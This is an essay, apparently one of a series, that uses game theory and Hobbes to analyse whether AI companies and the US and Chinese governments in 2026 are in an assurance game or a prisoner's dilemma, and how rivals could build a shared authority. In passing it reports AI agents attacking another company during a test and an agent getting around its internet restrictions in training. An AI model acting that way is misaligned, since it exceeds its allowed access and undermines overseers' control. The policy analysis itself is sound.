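The August 2026 essay on the stag hunt assumes that winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, the chance of losing control is 20%, and nobody is beaten if neither side builds superintelligence. Under these assumptions, even a government that thinks defeat is twice as bad as catastrophe, at −18, would rather neither side built it than build it alone. But before holding back, it would need to be about 88% sure that its rival was doing the same, compared with 80% if it thought defeat and catastrophe equally bad. A government that would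 accept any risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat would need certainty, which no inspectorate can offer.

Hobbes would look for reasons within each side's own beliefs. Telling a defender of democracy that a race is dangerous may do little good if they already think the danger is worth it. Showing them that a rushed project could destroy democracy at home might do more. But Lloyd says nobody can know in advance whether a given scripture will support obedience, and the same is true of other creeds. Education is also slow. Hobbes was planning for the next generation, whereas developers may build a decisive system before today's students are in charge.

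Appealing to a shared danger may not work on someone who would welcome human extinction if capable machines survived. Others could still cooperate to keep that person from getting the chips and electricity needed for a decisive system, which wouldn't require changing anyone's mind.

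## Which game are AI developers and governments playing in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their work during the year. President Trump, however, refused to slow down.

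Nobody can directly observe how a company or government ranks the possible outcomes, so this conduct is the best evidence of those rankings. Interpreting it requires at least a rough idea of the first-mover advantage, the danger one racer adds, the further danger a second adds, and how much of the harm falls on the racer.

### What companies stand to gain and lose

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such short leads make being first less valuable, because a company that is second in spring may be first by autumn. But being first at the right time can matter a great deal. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public.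 Anthropic's sale in November raised $81 billion, more than any other in history, and it might have raised much less if the company had looked second-best that month.

Leads may also soon last longer. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If the best system is also the best at making a better one, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. A larger first-mover advantage pushes the game toward a prisoner's dilemma, but the same process also makes racing more dangerous, which pushes it toward an assurance game. With the usual numbers in RAND's model, the first-mover advantage is 8, the racing gain is 2, and a shared catastrophe cost c above 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the first-mover advantage doubled to 16, c would have to be above 4. (These numbers and the others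 below are only illustrative.) With that larger advantage, a company could believe that the danger had tripled, raising c from 1 to 3, and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

One careless company is enough to harm others. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A second company adds its own chance of an accident, and Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. But the race would be a game of chicken only if rivalry made both companies much more careless. For example, according to Homeland Security News Wire, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. There is little evidence that AI companies affect each other so strongly.

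Most of the damage from an attack on the internet would fall on people outside the company. If c is 3 but a company expects to bear only a third of it, the company treats c as 1 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that counted the whole loss would be in an assurance game. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap between their own loss and the total loss. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken their liability. The gap mostly disappears for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the company's owners and staff would die too.

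### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise implied that holding back alone could be better than joint racing (S above P), while the new policy implies the opposite, at least when rivals are close. The new ranking fits a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game, and Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader pauses only if it will probably still win. It counts against chicken, in which a company gives way to a rival that is certain to race.

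OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that racing is not dominant than they first appear, because OpenAI had private reasons to stop. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on its rivals pausing too. But a system that attacks strangers during training is hard to sell and could bring lawsuits, so a company with no rivals might have done the same. The pauses would be better evidence of restraint if they had continued after OpenAI had solved its own security problem.

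Anthropic's delay has a similar weakness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. He said the reasons were better security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October, in the document it filed before selling shares, where it said the purpose was to protect the model from theft. A company determined to win would also want to stop rivals from stealing its model.

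Other details suggest that Anthropic gave up real progress by delaying. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks is almost half of its lead. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as Anthropic would have made in twelve weeks in 2025. But a company that works twice as fast for 46 weeks of the year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the year before, so Anthropic has slowed down only compared with what it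 could have done.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. If investors, customers or recruits do reward caution, S is higher than it looks. Amodei relies on this effect in his "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work well for safety tests or published risk reports, where a company loses little by copying its rivals. It is less likely to make companies slow down, because many recruits and investors also want to join or back the company with the best model.

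### What the companies would do together

Anthropic would accept stricter limits as a rule for everyone than it adopts alone, and this difference may be the most informative fact about the company. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, while Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He divided his September plan in the same way. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies, and then among governments.

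According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the industry needs common safety rules, because without them a more cautious company will lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. These positions fit an assurance game, where each company is willing to hold back if the others do, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where two companies would want a rule that bound them both. The statements therefore count against Deadlock, but they don't show what a company would do if it could break the rule unnoticed.

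Employees took a similar position before their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by September. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This puts P above S, as in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It could help moderates who wrongly thought they were alone, but the signatories do not control their companies.

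Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the other company heads, implying in September that the industry did not need to slow down. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta was behind the leading companies and would have gained from a slowdown that bound only them, but the proposed one would have bound everyone. Opposing it fits Deadlock, and the delay to Muse can be explained by the harm that releasing it could have done to Meta itself. Zuckerberg may also have opposed the proposal because he expected the leaders to write rules that kept Meta behind them.

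Google's position is less clear. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, and had already proposed an industry body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a very reliable source, says that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not agreed to any limit that these releases would break, and Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay.

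### Aumann's objection

Many of these statements would be in a company's interest even if it meant to race. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection to agreements in assurance games. In his example, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both players like joint cooperation best, but each needs to be 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate before doing so. If they meet beforehand, even a player who has decided not to cooperate will promise to, because persuading the other to cooperate raises that player's payoff from 7 to 8. Since both kinds of player make the same promise, it gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

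The objection applies whenever T is above P, which is almost certainly true of AI companies. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains customers whether or not it slows down too, so Altman had reason to write that he agreed with Amodei even if he didn't intend to slow down. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gave him another reason to be friendly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole of Amodei's plan.

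A request for a law is harder to dismiss, because a law would slow the company that asked for it as well as its rivals. The main suspicion is that the law would help established companies more than it hurt them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply, so the rules would protect them from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company asking for a slower pace was winning the race.

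Even if the critics are right that a company wants rules to protect its profits, it may still keep to an enforced limit. In Deadlock, its payoffs might be T = 9, P = 7, R = 6 and S = 5. If a common limit also kept out newcomers, and this was worth 2 to an established company, R would rise to 8. The company would then prefer joint restraint to joint racing even if it did not fear AI. But T would still be higher than R, so it would cheat if it could. A company that asks for rules to protect its profits therefore needs stricter enforcement than one that asks for them out of fear.

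### Signals that would cost a racer more

A signal is more convincing if sending it would hurt a company that plans to race but not one that plans to hold back. Letting in outside evaluators is the best example so far. Evaluators could discover secret racing, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that revealing internal progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. METR's report that Anthropic had doubled its pace was embarrassing because the company was calling for a slowdown, which suggests that the access had some value as a signal.

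It is less clear how much access the companies will eventually allow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. That concern is reasonable, but a dishonest company could also use it as an excuse. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

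Outsiders could not check the November delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for pretraining or would see the day it began. Anthropic could have made the delay more informative by announcing the date and the amount of computing power in advance and having an evaluator confirm both. The most credible statement about the delay was probably the one in the share-sale document, because a company can be liable for a false statement there even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. Hobbes thought that words gave little assurance without a sovereign to enforce them. American companies have a sovereign, which can make some of their statements more credible by punishing false ones. It can also punish a listed company for knowingly misleading investors in an essay, but knowing deception is harder to prove.

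Giving up money would also be a signal if the company really gave it up. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Altman said that a public share sale that year would be "ill-advised" because of AI safety concerns. But the International Business Times reports that OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees to expect a sale in 2027 at the earliest, so the decision may have cost the company little. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said in October that the delay had likely used up much of a lead of several months. Because he said this only afterwards, it could not have encouraged rivals to hold back at the time, but they can consider it now. The signal is not conclusive, because Anthropic also had reason to fear being blamed for cyberattacks by people using the model.

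### What governments stand to gain and lose

A government can stop an AI company far more easily than it can stop another government, because nobody can order the United States or China to stop. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's newest models under export-control rules, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

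American officials say that whichever of the two countries moves first will gain an enormous advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", and Trump's slogan about winning implies much the same. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this view to a belief that the first country to reach something like AGI will use it for lasting strategic gain, which makes the contest zero-sum. Governments act on their beliefs whether or not they are true, and this one could be wrong, since both countries have nuclear weapons and the loser might soon catch up.

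Trump's statements are again the most direct evidence of how the U.S. government rates the danger. Soon after Amodei's September essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If he meant it, he puts c close to zero, and racing is the dominant strategy for the United States. If he also thinks faster development is good on balance, the game is Deadlock. Homeland Security News Wire attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. That reason would also fit an assurance game, because a country that fears being left behind may be willing to slow down if its rival does.

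Trump's refusal is better evidence than the companies' promises. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a government has nothing to gain by convincing its rival that it will race, since it does better if the rival holds back. In a game of chicken, it might do so to make the rival give way. It might also say it will race to please voters and investors at home. That explanation is quite plausible, so Trump's words do not show what he would do if China made a serious offer.

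A country bears more of the harm from its own racing than a company does, because damage to any of its citizens or businesses is part of its own loss. But it may still ignore damage abroad. Most of the danger probably arises once the first country races, so the game between two countries is unlikely to be chicken.

### How the proposal looks from Beijing

China had good reason to raise Aumann's objection against Amodei. His plan asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Amodei wanted China to slow down so that America could stay ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China responded by calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt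 to preserve American dominance.

The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model and places Amodei's essay in "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. It objects that only a greater fear of catastrophe, not the loss of chips, makes the laggard stop. The model supports this objection, and a wider gap makes the laggard even more willing to race. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a laggard that is 0.2 behind a pausing leader keeps racing as long as C, the harm from uncontrolled AI, is below about 3.6. If the gap widens to 0.3, it keeps racing up to about 3.9, because pausing now leaves it with almost no chance of winning. But the chance that the laggard wins and loses control of its system falls from about 6% to about 3%. Chip controls could therefore make the world safer while making China less willing to cooperate.

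The restrictions may also work in practice. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that computing power would probably decide the competition and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. Anthropic has also said that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of the restrictions. Both were arguing for American policies to preserve that lead, so neither is a neutral source. Amodei puts American models 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones at most. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, so it is a weaker signal to China than to OpenAI.

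China's payoffs are much harder to judge than America's. Its objection to Amodei's plan doesn't show that it would refuse an agreement on equal terms. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so they see at least some shared danger, but a hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country.

### One race, several games

In the United States in 2026, company leaders say the danger is serious, while the president says it is a hoax. If they all mean what they say, some of the companies are closer to an assurance game than their government is. The August essay on the stag hunt left open the opposite possibility, that company leaders might be in a prisoner's dilemma while their government was in an assurance game.

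The game also depends on whether restraint means slowing down or stopping. Amodei wants to go more slowly but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country paused, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his payoffs could be those of an assurance game for slowing down and of Deadlock for stopping. Another company might have assurance-game payoffs for both, and the two would seem to agree until somebody proposed an actual limit.

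Further incidents could change the game within months. A serious attack by uncontrolled agents might convince a government that c was well above the racing gain, or that AI was a powerful weapon it had to have first. Roussel and colleagues expect growing fear of catastrophe to make a pause more attractive, but it will do so only if estimates of the prize do not rise as fast.

The table gives a judgement for each group of players at the end of 2026. The last column describes evidence that should change it.

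| Players | Most likely game | Confidence | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, on slowing down | Assurance game | Slightly more likely than not | One speeds up after evaluators confirm that the other has slowed |
| The two leaders and companies further behind | Assurance game for the leaders, prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock for some of the others | Low | Meta or another follower accepts a limit that evaluators can check |
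| The United States and China | Prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock as the US government describes it, unknown for China | Low | Washington offers to slow down if inspectors can confirm that China has too |

The judgement about OpenAI and Anthropic rests mainly on the common rules they would accept and the access they have given evaluators. Their pauses are weaker evidence, because each company could have paused to protect itself. A prisoner's dilemma remains quite possible, especially if self-improving AI makes a lead permanent. Each company would then have much more to gain by cheating. Neither has yet faced a rival that was certainly holding back and had to choose between doing the same and taking a decisive lead.

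The judgement about the two countries depends heavily on one president's stated beliefs. Another president, or the same one after a disaster, could consider the danger much greater even if China's behaviour did not change. If China already preferred joint restraint to racing alone, both countries would then be in an assurance game, but neither would know it, and each could keep racing for fear of the other.

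## How could rivals create an authority over themselves?

Two governments that feared a race might want an authority strong enough to hold them both to a slower pace, but it is hard to see how anyone in a state of nature could create one. Hobbes's people set up their sovereign by agreement, yet he thinks agreements do little to bind people unless a sovereign enforces them. People who can't keep agreements can't keep the one that creates the sovereign, and people who can keep them might not need a sovereign, because they could agree to leave each other alone. Zenzinger calls this "Hobbes's dilemma".

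Hobbes says little about how people would create a sovereign. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, everyone first agrees with everyone else to accept whomever the majority chooses. They then vote, and even those who voted against the winner must authorise the winner's actions as their own. In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler points out that the sovereign promises nothing in return. People make the covenant with one another and hand over the power to govern as a free gift, so the only promises they have to rely on are each other's.

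### Hampton's way out

Jean Hampton argued that people who face prisoner's dilemmas every day need not face another when they try to escape. In Zenzinger's account of her argument, two people must each decide whether to surrender to a sovereign they have already chosen. The best outcome for each is that both surrender, and the second best is to surrender alone. The third is that both refuse, which puts them back at war. The worst is to refuse alone and face the combined force of the sovereign and the other person. Each therefore does better to surrender, whatever the other does. A non-aggression pact is different, because someone may gain by attacking a neighbour who keeps it.

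An authority created by rivals only works if it has some force from the start. A new AI agency with a few hundred inspectors would not frighten the United States or China. If China obeyed the agency and the United States refused, the United States would face no stronger an opponent than before. The agency would need to control something both countries wanted, such as the supply of advanced chips, before refusing alone became the worst choice.

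### Choosing between two authorities

People also have to settle who will rule. Hampton treats this as a battle of the sexes, a game named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Everyone would most like to be sovereign, but would rather obey someone else than have no sovereign. Pomona College's *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* gives an example with two candidates, Charles and Oliver, presumably King Charles I and Oliver Cromwell. Each player has a favourite, and both do worst if they back different men.

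Suppose the United States and China are racing and get 5 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3. An agency that held both to a slower pace would bring them 6 each on average. The host country gets half a point more and the other half a point less, because the host supplies more of the staff and learns more from the inspections. If they back different agencies, neither agency works and the race goes on. (These numbers and those below are only illustrative.)

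| | China backs an agency in Washington | China backs an agency in Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The US backs Washington** | US 6.5, China 5.5 | US 5, China 5 |
| **The US backs Beijing** | US 5, China 5 | US 5.5, China 6.5 |

Both countries backing Washington is an equilibrium, and so is both backing Beijing. If the United States is sure that China will insist on Beijing, it does better to agree and get 5.5 than to refuse and get 5. But each can hope the other will give way. In the mixed equilibrium, each backs its own capital three times out of four. They then agree only 37.5% of the time and average about 5.4, slightly less than the 5.5 either would get by conceding at the start.

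As in chicken, a coin toss would do better, giving each country an average payoff of 6. The countries could also take turns as host. Hampton suggests side payments, such as a promise to yield next time, but Zenzinger objects that shortsighted people would not value a favour that far off. A president with two years left in office may not value it either, and might prefer something immediate, such as the right to name the agency's first director.

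Sometimes one candidate stands out, and people choose it because they expect others to choose it too. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that an outcome can stand out because it is just, and that political institutions rest on this kind of selection. An agency in Vienna might bring each country a payoff of 6. Vienna already hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, so each government could expect the other to think of it. Geneva would be about as neutral, so the two governments would lose little by settling for either city.

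Hobbes's majority vote works less well with two players. Hampton imagines a series of ballots. On the first, everyone votes for themselves. On later ballots, they switch to candidates they would be willing to obey and who could win, until someone has a majority. The United States and China could tie forever unless other countries voted too.

In *Electing the Leviathan*, Mikelman (2014) thinks Hobbes cared about the ruler's abilities, since Hobbes blames some disorder on the sovereign's own faults and hopes that a sovereign will read *Leviathan*. Russell Hardin had argued that it hardly matters who becomes sovereign, because people are roughly equal in every way that counts. Mikelman replies that if this were true, a lottery would work as well as an election and take less time. AI rivals could reasonably use a lottery to choose the host city for a shared authority, but it would be a poor way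 to choose the inspectors, because incompetent ones would miss secret projects.

### Who pays for enforcement?

A sovereign needs people to catch criminals. Everyone wants criminals caught, but each person would rather leave the danger to others. The sovereign could threaten people into serving, but the threat isn't credible until enough people already serve. Zenzinger thinks Hobbes's people may therefore be unable to give their sovereign any power.

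Hampton replies that free-riding is not always a prisoner's dilemma and uses David Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. If draining it takes two of three neighbours and one has already agreed to help, a second should join in, because otherwise the meadow stays wet.

An AI agency could work in the same way. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each get 6 if the agency works and 5 if it does not. The agency needs support from at least two of them, and supporting it lowers a player's payoff by 0.4. A player who supports it alone gets 4.6 instead of 5. If exactly one other player supports it, joining raises a player's payoff from 5 to 5.6. If both others support it, a player gets 6 by staying out and 5.6 by joining. Neither move is dominant, so the three might well support the agency, but they would argue about which of them could stay out.

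Punishing a violator may be harder than paying for inspectors. If China broke a limit, American sanctions would hurt American companies too, while other countries could keep trading with China and still benefit from any safety the sanctions produced. Few countries are strong enough to punish a superpower, so the burden would fall mainly on the other superpower.

Moehler, who postpones punishment until a society exists, assumes that enforcement takes less from people than they gain by forming the society. This is true in the example, where two contributions total 0.8 and the three players together gain 3. If he is right that punishment can come later, rivals could start with inspectors and then add penalties. This would work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would cheat before the penalties began.

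### What would an AI authority have to settle?

The host city is probably the easiest question. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. China presented it as a forum for cooperation, not as a body that would limit anyone's AI. But an American government might still see it as the option Beijing prefers in the battle of the sexes, and refuse to join for that reason.

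Choosing inspectors is harder, because those who know enough to recognise a dangerous project mostly work for the companies or governments they would inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance that do not all depend on the same people. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs building and testing. Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if it were in every state's interest.

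In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would track AI chips, restrict dangerous research, and ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. The RAND proposal mainly covers how to check compliance with a rule, while this one also includes the rule itself. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it.

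The form of the cap also determines whether the leader keeps its lead. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some measure and the follower's scores 80. If both may improve by 20% a year, they reach 120 and 96 in the first year, and the leader stays ahead. If nobody may go above 110, the follower can catch up. The leader will therefore want a limit on the rate of progress, and the follower will want a ceiling. The Institute's limit is lower than the computation used to train the leading models of 2023, so neither country could train a larger model than it already has. But both could keep using their existing models, and the country with better ones would still be ahead.

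American chip controls make this dispute worse. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A cap based on the chips each country already had would make the effect of such controls permanent. China would probably want the controls lifted first, and the United States would probably want to see the cap working before lifting them.

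### What the White House accord can compel

American companies already have a government above them, so they could have a domestic authority without solving Hobbes's dilemma. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

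Companies signed the accord voluntarily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it is not a law and creates no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could solve part of this coordination problem. If they all settled on the same tests, outsiders could compare the results and notice any company that refused to be tested.

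The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company in Deadlock, which prefers joint racing to joint restraint, could sign it without giving up anything it cared about. This may explain why Mark Zuckerberg, who had resisted a slowdown earlier that month, called the accord a "significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

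Congress could make the commitments compulsory, and the signatories accepted that this might one day make sense. The administration is moving in a different direction. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. A body with that purpose might eventually restrain American companies, but China could hardly accept it as a neutral authority.

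### What state laws can compel

California can punish AI companies, but only lightly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

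A fine of $1 million would not change the payoffs of a company that had just raised $81 billion from a share sale. The duty to report is probably more useful, because it gives officials information that a company might prefer to hide. California's law doesn't require an outside audit, whereas the accord provides for audits but has no penalties. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory would combine audits with penalties.

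The states also have the federal government above them. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override those laws, and it might pass a stronger federal law in their place or none at all.

### What the US–China dialogue can compel

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither step allows either country to inspect or punish the other.

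The September announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share, as the Greek news site InfoCom reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. California already requires such reports, but companies send them to the state, not to the federal officials who would warn Beijing.

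On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. This could help them choose a common test, even if neither government trusted the other to run it. A shared test is also much easier to accept than a shared authority, since each country can use it and keep the results to itself.

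Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that there was no major breakthrough and that China had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but each country could keep it and still race to superintelligence.

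Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now. But he thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. If the rivals' problem is a lack of assurance, as Moehler thinks, such talks would be a sensible place to begin.

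### When the race is better than a rival's rule

The battle of the sexes assumes that everyone prefers any authority to none, but a country might prefer no authority to one its rival controls. Suppose the country that hosts the agency gets 8 and the other gets only 4, because the host can use inspections to steal secrets or slow its rival down. Each country will then back its own agency whatever the other does, so both will race and get 5. An agency in Vienna would still give them 6 each, but only if both believed it would stay neutral.

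With average payoffs of 6, a country will accept the other's agency only if being the guest lowers its payoff by less than 1 compared with neutral restraint. If the shared danger c rose from 1 to 3, joint racing would bring 3 instead of 5, and the country would accept a loss of up to 3. Greater fear of AI can therefore make a country more willing to accept a rival's rule.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* explains that Hobbes thought people had to give the sovereign absolute authority if society was to survive. John Locke answered in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes by running to a lion. Hobbes had already replied to this kind of complaint in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, saying that the worst a government can do is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. But he also thought that kings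 could live without a ruler above them and still protect their subjects. His reply is therefore weaker when the players are states, unless racing to build AI is much more dangerous than the rivalries he knew.

An AI authority could become dangerous even if no country controlled it. To stop secret projects, it might need the power to enter any data centre and shut it down. If it also kept the most advanced AI for its own use, its staff could gain the decisive advantage that everyone else had given up. Suppose a working authority is worth 6 to each country, but has a probability r of turning into a tyranny worth −10. The authority is then worth 6 − 16r on average. If racing is worth 5, the authority is better only if r is below about 6%. If racing is worth only 3, the countries could accept a risk of up to about 19%.

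Giving the authority less power would reduce that risk. In *Instituting the Hobbesian commonwealth*, Vanderschraaf (2001) argues that on Hobbes's assumptions, people who choose their government end up with essentially the same one as people forced to obey a conqueror. This makes their agreement a weak justification for Hobbes's absolute ruler. Vanderschraaf suggests dropping Hobbes's claim that absolute monarchy is best, and thinks the same kind of agreement could then help justify a democracy.

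The United States and China could protect themselves by each keeping a veto over the agency's decisions. Both have a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so neither has to fear that the Council will order sanctions against it. An AI agency with the same rule could act against a reckless developer in a third country, where the two governments would often agree, but it could not punish either of them for racing.
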